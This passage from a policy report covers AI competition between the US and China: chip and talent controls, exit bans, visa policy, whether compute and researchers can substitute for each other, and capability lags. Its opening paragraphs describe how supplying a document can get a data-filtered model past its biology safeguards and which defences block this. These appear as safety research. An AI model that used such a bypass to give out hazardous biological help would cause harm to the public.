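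They also acknowledge uncertainty about the assumption behind the higher levels, that a model needs experimental results to predict how dangerous a virus will be. Some models already predict how well a virus will replicate or survive from genetic sequences alone. If larger models can predict transmissibility in the same way, restricting experimental data will achieve less, and the levels will need revising.

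An attacker may be able to get around data filtering without retraining the model, by giving it a document that contains the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the models performed well. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document can read it without a model. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so if a capable model can combine hundreds of papers that its user could not understand.

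Companies that keep their weights private could use this weakness by training a model without the dangerous material and connecting it to a separate database only for trusted users. *BioTIER* (2026), which provides test questions for checking whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, makes a similar recommendation. Developers would remove the most hazardous material from training and have their models refuse questions about it, while verified scientists with institutional oversight could get help with the next most hazardous category. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has systematically set up such checks for biological AI.

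## Can skilled people be controlled?

Governments try to influence where skilled people live, whom they work for and what information they may see. This is harder than controlling chips because people have rights and make their own choices, and anyone who crosses a border takes their knowledge with them.

### What people carry that papers do not

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied it by following British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser developed in Canada. Its makers had published the design, but no laboratory in the study got the laser working from written sources alone. Every laboratory that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. Some details that mattered, such as the length of one wire, had not seemed worth mentioning.

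Training a large model takes similar skill. Meta published a logbook from the training of OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters that it released in 2022. The run used about 1,000 Nvidia chips for two months, and hardware failures forced the engineers to restart it by hand at least 35 times. Several times the model's errors began to grow instead of shrinking, and the engineers had to decide whether to go back to a saved copy or alter how much each training step changed the model. Anyone can read what they did, but it is harder to learn from the logbook what to do when a different model fails in a different way.

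Experienced researchers also save computing power, because they can often judge from a small experiment whether an idea is worth testing at full scale. This judgement stays useful for longer than secret information does. Buck and Anders guess that an AI company's inside information is worth about 2.5 months of foresight, but their guess applies to unpublished results and plans, which soon go out of date. An engineer who has kept several large training runs stable will still be useful to a rival years later.

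Employers can therefore protect their secrets better than they can keep skills from reaching competitors. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year, by which time many secrets will be out of date. California, where most leading American developers are based, does not enforce noncompete agreements. An engineer there can join a rival the day after quitting, though taking the employer's files would be theft, as in the Ding case.

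Human rights law also limits how far governments can stop people from leaving. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, although a state may restrict that right by law to protect national security. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Restrictions can also lead skilled people to go elsewhere. A student who expects trouble leaving later may leave now, and a researcher who cannot get an American visa may take a job in Singapore or Beijing.

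### Where the researchers work

The most detailed recent count is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang (September 2026). NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors for its 2025 meeting, and Ma and Yang traced more than 10,000 of those authors from first degree to current employer. The researchers had reported their own career histories on the website where they submitted papers, according to Stan's *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (2026).

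| NeurIPS authors in the sample | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Took their first degree in China | 46% | 57% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, share working there | 57% | 69% |

The last two rows help to explain the first. Multiplying them gives the share of all authors who both studied and work in China:

2022: 46% × 57% ≈ 26%

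2025: 57% × 69% ≈ 39%

If only 57% of Chinese graduates had stayed in 2025, as in 2022, the second figure would have been about 32%. So roughly half of the increase came from China educating a larger share of the authors, and the other half from more of them staying. Many Chinese graduates still leave, though. The share of authors who studied in China but work elsewhere fell only from about 20% of the sample to 18%.

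The United States still gains from migration overall. Of the authors, 13% earned their first degree there and 34% work there now. Carnegie reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These figures match the difference between where people studied and where they now work, so they cover moves over whole careers, not just those made in 2025. The United States also keeps 89% of the researchers it educates, a higher share than China.

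The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026) reports that Ma attributes the change both to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot making Chinese jobs more attractive and to American visas becoming harder to get. The study cannot separate the two effects.

A sample from one conference probably also undercounts the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose knowledge a rival would most like to have, because companies that keep their methods secret publish less. Peking University replaced Google as the top employer between 2022 and 2025, but Google's slower publishing may account for some of that change. Carnegie defends the choice of conference because it allows comparison over time. That comparison is reliable only if companies' publishing habits stay about the same, and several American companies have become more secretive since 2022. The 2022 edition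 also used a much smaller sample.

A separate *Economist* analysis found that the share of NeurIPS authors who had started out in China rose from 29% in 2019 to 51% in 2025. This supports the trend, but the data come from the same conference. China's lead looks larger in broader counts. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of nearly four to one, compared with about 1.2 to one in Carnegie's more selective group. No public count covers the few hundred people who know how to carry out the largest training runs.

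### Who built DeepSeek

In a 2026 study from the Hoover Institution and Stanford University, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 people who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. They knew the past employers and universities of 271 of them. Of these, 145, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Depending on the histories of the other 85, the share for the whole group could be from 41% to 65%.

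American visa policy could have had little effect on people who never tried to study or work abroad. But foreign experience may have mattered more at the top of the company. Of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten are known to have had purely Chinese careers. The 80 authors with some American experience were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them now work in China.

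Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States trains researchers who then leave. They can't tell from their data how often that happens, because everyone in their sample worked on DeepSeek's papers. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who stayed at Google would not be included. Carnegie's sample includes both researchers who stayed in the United States and those who left, and nearly a third of the researchers in it with Chinese first degrees work outside China.

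The career records also have gaps. The first edition of the study, *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), found a past or present Chinese affiliation for only 89% of DeepSeek's authors, although all of them had contributed to the Chinese company's papers. Citation counts are also an uncertain guide to ability. The median count for DeepSeek's authors rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers had begun to cite DeepSeek's papers.

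### China's exit controls

China's new border regulation, which took effect on 15 September 2026, lets the commerce ministry and other national authorities bar some citizens from leaving the country. Under Article 4, they can do this to citizens who break the rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. This bar has no time limit, while those for the article's other offences last between six months and three years, according to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). Officials must give written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. That exception could cover many of the cases the government wrote the rule for.

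Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, read Article 4 narrowly. They say officials must find an actual violation, so a person's job or employer is not enough. On that reading, an engineer's plan to join a foreign company would not by itself justify a ban. Song and Guan still advise companies to do a legal review before key staff join an overseas competitor, since a conversation or a remote login could count as transferring controlled technology.

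China's immigration agency says the new exit-entry rules will not affect ordinary tourism, study or business. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), an unnamed professor at a Chinese police university accuses Western critics of a double standard. The article notes that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security.

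But the reach of the Chinese rule depends on how officials define a violation. In AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says that such offences "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the rule only from actual cases. The draft list of 23 controlled AI technologies could widen the rule's reach. Xinhua quotes the commerce ministry as saying the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If officials apply that test to what an engineer remembers, explaining an unpublished training method to a new foreign employer could be an illegal export. Published methods would remain exempt, so the rule would mainly affect knowledge that people cannot get from papers.

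The government has reportedly gone further in private. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad. The sources were anonymous, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). China had long placed similar limits on university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies.

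In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. The measures are not a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families they affect. They would give an executive travelling alone a strong reason to come back. Their legal basis is uncertain because they seem to depend on a person's job, which Song and Guan say cannot justify a ban under Article 4.

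These controls apply mainly to people who have already become important in China. They do little to stop a 22-year-old from leaving for a doctorate, and they give that student a reason to go before becoming well known. Bloomberg expects ambitious researchers to have to decide early in their careers whether to leave. Carnegie's 2025 data predates the controls, so it can't show their effect.

### The Manus deal

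China has also used its power over people to undo a company sale. Manus makes an AI agent that does tasks such as research and coding. The agent is built on other companies' models, so much of what a buyer would gain was the team. Manus's developer, Butterfly Effect, had offices in Beijing and Wuhan until it turned Manus into a Singapore company in mid-2025 and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

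Meta bought Manus for more than $2 billion that December. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, though Meta said the deal complied with the law (ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026)). The Japanese trade-security centre CISTEC cites press reports that China barred Manus's chief executive from leaving the country in March 2026. That was six months before the new regulation gave such bans a clearer legal basis.

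China blocked Meta's purchase of Manus in April (Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026)). In June, early investors including Tencent were planning to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Manus announced its separation from Meta in August. By September it was independent again under its original founders (TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026)).

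The company remained within China's reach after it moved to Singapore. A founder with family, property or investors in China is still exposed to pressure there. But reversing a sale does not remove what Meta's engineers learned from their new colleagues in the meantime. That knowledge is harder to erase than the user data Manus holds.

Other founders can also see from the case that moving late is risky. Some may decide to sell only to Chinese buyers, as Beijing would like. Others may start their companies abroad, before they have any technology that China could claim.

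### US visas and deemed exports

The United States mostly controls who enters the country. A 2020 proclamation by President Trump, still in force, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. CSET estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could keep out 3,000 to 5,000 new graduate students a year.

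The case for the restriction is that it keeps students from taking American methods home, and that the Chinese government can pressure people with relatives in China. Damien Ma argued in the *Washington Post* for lifting it because America's progress in AI relies heavily on Chinese researchers. The restriction made more sense when students refused a visa had nowhere comparable to go, but Peking and Tsinghua now employ more of the researchers Carnegie counts as elite than any other institution.

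A second obstacle is the cost of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on many new applications for a year, and his administration has since proposed a fee of $103,265, as Stan reports. A leading AI company that pays a researcher millions can afford this, but a university or small start-up often can't, so the fee mostly affects people early in their careers. The government said the fee was meant to protect American workers, and it doesn't distinguish researchers who might leak secrets from those who wouldn't.

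Once a foreign researcher is in the United States, the deemed-export rule applies. It treats sharing controlled technology with them, including source code and spoken explanations, as an export to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The employer may therefore need a licence before assigning the researcher to a project, and companies applying for an H-1B visa must state whether they will need one. Permanent residents of the United States are exempt, so two Chinese engineers at the same company may be under different rules.

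The exclusions for published information and fundamental research apply here too, and no control category covers ordinary methods for training language models, so most AI research needs no licence. BIS exempted deemed exports even from its October 2023 licence requirements for advanced chip technology. It had good reason to be careful. An earlier edition of the talent study, from the think tank MacroPolo, found that 38% of the elite AI researchers working in the United States had first degrees from China. Carnegie reports that the share has since risen by four percentage points, which would make it about 42%. Many of these researchers will have become citizens or permanent residents, but a licence requirement for training methods could still disrupt much of the workforce.

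The June 2026 order on Anthropic's two newest models also covered the company's own foreign employees. A rule that broad might protect a secret from one disloyal employee, but it would keep loyal ones from their work, and some of them might look for jobs abroad.

### The case of Qian Xuesen

The United States tried both keeping the scientist Qian Xuesen in the country and sending him away. He came from China in 1935 to study aeronautics, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 officials accused him of having been a Communist, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance, ending much of his work.

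When the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen tried to leave the United States for China, the government seized his papers and detained him for two weeks. It then kept him in the Los Angeles area for five years, partly so that his military knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, after talks in which China released captured American airmen.

Qian became a leader of China's missile programme. China launched its first ballistic missile in 1960, tested one with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and put a satellite into orbit in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior US Navy official when Qian lost his clearance, later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

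China might have built missiles without Qian. The Soviet Union supplied designs and advisers until 1960, and thousands of other engineers worked on the programme, so nobody can say how many years he saved. But the five-year delay did not achieve what American officials hoped. It made his secrets less useful, but he still knew how to organise a large research programme and train people to run it. An AI researcher's secrets would go out of date much sooner, but a similar delay would still leave most of the researcher's skill intact.

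Qian's case differs from an ordinary visa refusal because he had already spent fifteen years in American research and had applied for citizenship. Refusing an unknown student gives a rival much less than Qian's departure did. The benefit to the refusing country is also much less certain, since nobody can tell which student would have become as important as Qian.

### Recruiting and keeping people

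China has tried to attract foreign scientists as well as keep its own. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for scientists and offered large research grants, according to *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), a *New York Times* story in The Straits Times. Both that story and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) report poor results. Carnegie counts 30 AI researchers from China in the United States for every American one in China, down from 46 in 2022.

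Exit controls may make it harder for China to recruit foreign researchers, who have to consider the risk of being unable to go home. CISTEC notes that existing Chinese law can also stop foreigners from leaving if they are suspects in a criminal case, and that this could cover breaches of export controls. Chong pointed to the case of Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June 2026.

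China has done better with its own emigrants. Dongbo Shi and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that a programme for young Chinese scientists abroad mostly failed to attract the very best, but those who accepted published more than similar scientists who stayed overseas, largely because they received more funding and larger teams. Stan reports that private Chinese AI and chip firms are now giving engineers shares to keep them from leaving.

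Other countries can gain from these restrictions too. South Korea keeps 77% of the AI researchers it educates, and two Singapore universities have entered Carnegie's top 20 institutions since 2022. American companies can offer researchers more chips than almost any Chinese employer, which matters to people who want to test ideas on large models. A new visa rule could remove that advantage by keeping those people out.

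A government can stop engineers from leaving the country, but it is much harder to make them do original work afterwards. Good jobs and research funding add to a country's supply of skilled people without forcing anyone to stay. They cost money and cannot guarantee loyalty, but they give the people they attract a reason to share what they know.

### When AI systems do the research

All these policies assume that developers will keep needing many skilled people. AI systems already do much of the work that junior engineers used to do. In an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae reported, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

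Research involves more than writing code. In a September post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

These figures do not mean that Anthropic makes progress 45 times as fast or could dismiss most of its engineers, because a model can write a great deal of code for experiments that nobody would have run before, and some of them will be useless. The 26% is an estimate that relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It does not measure how the same projects would have gone without Claude, or how much time people spent checking its work. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it benefits if investors think Claude can do research.

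A simple calculation gives an idea of the possible saving. Suppose that the 26% represents a quarter of the staff's former workload and that supervision takes no time. The same staff could then do at most:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as much work

If the share reached 90%, the limit would be tenfold. The last few tasks that need people therefore matter a great deal, and they may include those that depend most on tacit knowledge, such as deciding which experiment to run for a month on the largest cluster.

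In the near term, losing a leading researcher could hurt more than before, because one person can direct many AI agents. Losing an average programmer should matter less. Broad visa limits and fees would then be less effective at holding back a rival, while attempts to recruit or detain a few well-known people could become more aggressive.

If AI systems take over more of the judgement as well, a developer's research workforce will depend on its access to strong models and the chips to run them, so chip controls would also limit a rival's workforce. Some tacit knowledge might also become easier to steal. Engineers who work through AI agents leave written instructions and records of failed experiments, which a developer could use to train a model. A spy could then copy in an afternoon some of the skill that once took years of working together to pass on. An exit ban on the engineers would not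 prevent this.

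## If one input is blocked, can the others make up for it?

A developer that can't get enough chips may hire better researchers, adopt more efficient methods, train on the answers of a rival's model or let AI agents do more of its research. Whether these make up for the missing chips depends on whether the inputs are substitutes or complements. Coal and gas are substitutes in a power station that burns both, because it can use more gas when coal is scarce. Flour and ovens are complements in a bakery, which can't bake more bread by adding an oven once the flour has run out.

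If AI's inputs were perfect substitutes, blocking one would only change how a rival built its models. If they were strict complements, the scarcest input would limit progress, and a government would need to control only that one.

Most pairs of inputs fall between these extremes. Economists describe a pair by its elasticity of substitution, which measures how much firms change their mix of the two inputs when the relative price changes. If engineers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, and firms respond by using 2% more computing per engineer, the elasticity is 2. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 count as substitutes, and those below 1 as complements. At zero, firms use the two in fixed proportions whatever they cost.

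### Can researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for AI research using yearly figures on staff, wages and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got two incompatible answers.

When Whitfill and Wu measured compute in operations, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. Operations had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had shifted their spending towards computing. Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their budgets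 on experiments, which suggests that researchers could not replace experiments. On this measure the elasticity was about zero.

Whether careful researchers can make up for limited computing depends largely on how well small experiments predict large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-scale test, so careful researchers can save a great deal of computing. The transformer is a discouraging precedent because small experiments showed only a fraction of its advantage.

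The data are too limited to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, and they assumed that research always used a third as much compute as training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. A constant error in this ratio would have little effect, but if the ratio changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. The first result is also sensitive to how Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered their estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements.

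That difference matters a lot to a developer short of chips. Take one with a fourteenth of a leader's compute, roughly the ratio between Huawei's Horinger campus and the largest American data centre. Suppose that compute and labour count equally in the leader's research. A standard formula for research output is then:

research output = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

C and L are the developer's compute and labour as multiples of the leader's. Setting C to 1/14 and output to 1 gives the labour the developer needs to keep up:

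| Elasticity of substitution | Labour needed, compared with the leader |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 2.6 times |
| 1 | 14 times |
| 0.89 | About 50 times |
| 0.83 | About 380 times |
| Below about 0.79 | No amount is enough |

A rival could plausibly hire 2.6 times as many researchers, but not 380 times as many. AI agents could supply labour on that scale more cheaply than people, but they also need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the same kind of formula to a developer with unlimited AI researchers and a fixed stock of chips. At an elasticity of 0.83, the developer's software would improve about 30 times as fast as before. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would improve at most twice as fast, by the formula above.

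Researchers who run experiments seem to think that compute matters more than staff. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on DeepMind's Gemini team, who guessed that ten times the compute would make the programme about five times faster. Applied in reverse, the guess implies that a team with a fourteenth of the compute would work at about a sixth of the speed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing what they achieve, which would be a better test than guesses or old company accounts.

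### Catching up with better methods

Better methods are the most promising replacement for chips in training a model. They raise a developer's effective compute, which is its physical compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency.

Suppose again that a follower has a fourteenth of the leader's compute, with equally good methods to start with. Assume that the follower's methods become three times as efficient each year while its stock of chips stays the same. After one year its effective compute is 3/14 of the leader's present level, and after two years it is 9/14. It reaches that level when the gains from better methods multiply to 14:

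years = ln 14 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.4

The threefold rate is an assumption, so the table below also uses other published estimates. The follower may get more chips, so the last column assumes that its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI computing capacity did in one year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

| Yearly gain from methods | Years to reach the leader's present level, chips fixed | Chips growing 2.6-fold a year |
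|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 2.5 times | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 3 times | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 3.5 times | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 1.1 | 0.8 |

A follower that reaches the leader's present level will still be just as many years behind if the leader's methods and chips have improved at the same rates in the meantime. The gap shrinks only if the leader stops improving or its methods leak, and a leak closes only part of it. If the leader's secret methods were three times as efficient as the follower's, the total gap would be 42-fold. A leak would reduce it to 14-fold, and only more chips could close the rest.

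With methods improving threefold a year and chips 2.6-fold, the leader's effective compute grows 7.8-fold a year and doubles about every four months. A chip control that doubles the gap in chips therefore puts the follower only about four months further behind.

The calculation may overstate how much efficiency gains help the follower, because it assumes that every gain helps the leader and the follower equally. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that past estimates come from years when computing grew quickly. Some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have depended on their having more chips. A developer whose stock of chips stopped growing might not achieve a threefold gain.

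### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a company that seemed to do without chips. The published cost of training its V3 model comes from a simple sum:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 an hour ≈ $5.6 million

DeepSeek's technical report explained that this figure covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments with designs, methods and data. The figure also left out salaries and the price of the chips, since the $2 was an assumed rent. Another estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that Chinese companies spend about as large a share of their computing on experiments as OpenAI did. If DeepSeek was typical, the computing behind V3 cost about $56 million. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent had spent well over $1 billion on servers, which they could use for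 many things besides V3.

These figures measure different things, so they can all be right. The $5.6 million is a reasonable guide to what someone who already had the recipe, the data and the engineers would spend to repeat the run. The $294,000 that DeepSeek reported in *Nature* for its reasoning model R1 needs the same caution, because it covers only the further training that turned V3 into R1.

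DeepSeek's engineers used skill to make up for some of their hardware's limits. Because the H800 chip has slow connections, they set aside 20 of its 132 processing units to manage communication and wrote their own code for them. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart (2025) take the company's success as evidence that export controls are "necessary but insufficient" and that the United States must also compete for talent.

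The savings were less unusual than they first seemed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older. He thought training costs fell about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $30 million to train would cost $9 million to $13 million 7 to 10 months later. He also judged V3 the weaker model, which could explain the rest of the difference in cost. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, but the comparison is fair if his cost figure is right. On that view, V3 was roughly what a good laboratory should have been able to build at the end of 2024.

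DeepSeek has described chips as its main constraint. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news site 36Kr in July 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed up to four times as much computing as the best foreign ones to get the same result, with half of the difference due to methods and half to data. In December 2025, the DeepSeek-V3.2 technical report stated that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because the company had used less computing to train it. DeepSeek planned to fix this with more pretraining.

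DeepSeek's engineers could do a lot with their chips, but they still wanted more of them. They also failed to complete a training run for R2 on Huawei's chips, even though they had the methods, data and staff, which suggests that these inputs could not fully make up for a lack of suitable chips. DeepSeek may also have saved work by distilling American models, as American agencies allege.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

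Chinese models have trailed American models by an average of seven months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, according to Epoch AI. That is a smaller gap than would be expected if chips alone determined how capable models are. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months, and every model at the frontier in that time was American.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a similar lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. DeepSeek's own results had placed V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI estimated each model's ability from which test questions it answered correctly. It chose its tests before it knew the results and included some that were not public. V4 scored within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on mathematics contests, but 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on a non-public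 test of abstract reasoning.

The newest Chinese models may be closer, especially in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and tests by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, both covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that came out in June 2026:

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months |
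| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, all subjects | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |

In AISI's tests the year before, open-weight models had lagged by six to ten months. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a joint report in November that one can no longer assume a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity. The report cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's latest open model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

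Other figures make the gap look even smaller. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the difference in performance had fallen from 15% early in the year to about 3% by October. Such percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests, because when most models score above 90%, even a large difference in ability amounts to a few points. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin and Tang Jie, both of Tsinghua University. Zhang puts the lag at two to three months, and Tang says China still has to catch up in high-end chips. All these comparisons leave out any stronger models that companies have built but not yet released.

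The observed lag of seven months is about what the effective-compute calculation predicts, or slightly less. At a growth rate of 7.8-fold a year, the sixfold American lead in computing power that Rhodium Group expects for 2027 without stricter controls equals about ten months of growth, while seven months would correspond to a gap of only 3.3-fold. Distillation, open publication and good engineering could each account for some of the difference, but so could errors in the assumptions. A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to how much its best developer puts into one model.

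Under the strict controls that Rhodium describes, the lead would double, to twelvefold, and the predicted lag would grow to about fourteen or fifteen months. An extra four months might matter a great deal for the most dangerous abilities, but the delay would not keep China from eventually building the same models.

### Who gains from better methods

A more efficient method lets a follower reach an existing level of ability more cheaply and lets the leader reach a new one with the chips it already has. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown called these the access effect and the performance effect in a 2023 paper. DeepSeek's methods had both effects. Small developers copied them to build good models on modest budgets, while American laboratories could apply them on much larger clusters.

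The leader may even gain more, because some methods work best at large scale. But the access effect matters more to a government that fears one particular dangerous ability, since a year-old model with that ability is about as dangerous as a new one.

American developers also build efficient models. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of about the same ability, V4 was cheaper to use on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. A shortage of computing power may have pushed DeepSeek towards designs that are cheap to run, but American companies also have reason to save on computing, because they serve far more users.

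### Falling costs and fixed thresholds

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of running a model that reaches a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Training can stay expensive while this cost falls quickly, because developers can lower running costs by spending more on training, for example by training a small model on far more text than usual. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins also bring prices down.

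The rate at which prices fall varies widely between tests. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions was about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and had fallen to 0.04 cents within 18 months, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates for two mathematics tests, with falls of about 25-fold a year on one and only threefold on the other.

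Training costs also fall, though more slowly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

If the compute needed to train a model with a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that first takes 10^26 FLOP will take only 10^25 about two years later. A rule with a fixed compute threshold therefore misses more abilities each year.

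Better algorithms already weaken the US limit on rented chips. If they tripled training efficiency each year for two years after DeepSeek-V3's release, matching that model would take a ninth of the computing. A cluster at the limit could then train an equivalent model in about two weeks instead of four months.

Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with improving training methods, but it would also cover more and more people. A limit that started at 10^26 FLOP and fell threefold a year would reach 10^23 in a little over six years. Universities and small companies can already afford runs of that size. Hardware rules are even harder to adapt to running finished models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several common tests. Those tests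 may overstate what small models can do, but no licensing system could cover every gaming computer.

### Electricity and the weakest input

China's strongest physical input is electricity. China uses about twice as much as the United States, according to ARI, and its government can plan power lines and data centres together. But American data centres used an estimated 184 to 231 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 140 in China.

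Developers can sometimes make up for a shortage of one input with more of another. DeepSeek's engineers made up for slow connections between chips, and developers short of human text have generated more text. ARI argues that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input", which treats the inputs as strict complements, meaning that none can make up for a lack of another. That is too strong as a general rule, although chips do sit idle without power, and a powered data centre is useless without text to learn from or engineers to run it. The substitutes often need computing power themselves, whether to generate text or to run AI agents that stand in for researchers. Having plenty of chips can therefore help a developer relieve several other shortages, but there are fewer ways to make up for a shortage of chips.

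Cheap electricity can make up for less efficient chips. A chip made on an older process does less work for each unit of energy, but a country with power to spare can tolerate the waste. SemiAnalysis calculated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip rack and drew almost four times as much electricity. Extra power can't replace chips that Huawei is unable to make because it has no memory to put in them.

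A rough calculation suggests that more power stations would do little for China's AI developers at present. Horinger has cooling for about 286 megawatts and an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. At the same power per H100-equivalent, all the chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would draw about 3 gigawatts. Running all year, they would use about 27 terawatt-hours, roughly a fifth of what China's data centres used in 2024. China can easily supply that.

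Nvidia's customers can get chips but are short of power to run them. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts. At that rate, the chips Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 would need roughly 17 gigawatts, or 145 terawatt-hours over a year. That is well over half of what all American data centres used in 2024, though some of the chips will go to other countries. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that he had chips he could not plug in because he lacked buildings with power. Ben Buchanan told ChinaTalk that a lead in computing only gives the United States time, and that the country gets no credit for a lead it fails to use.

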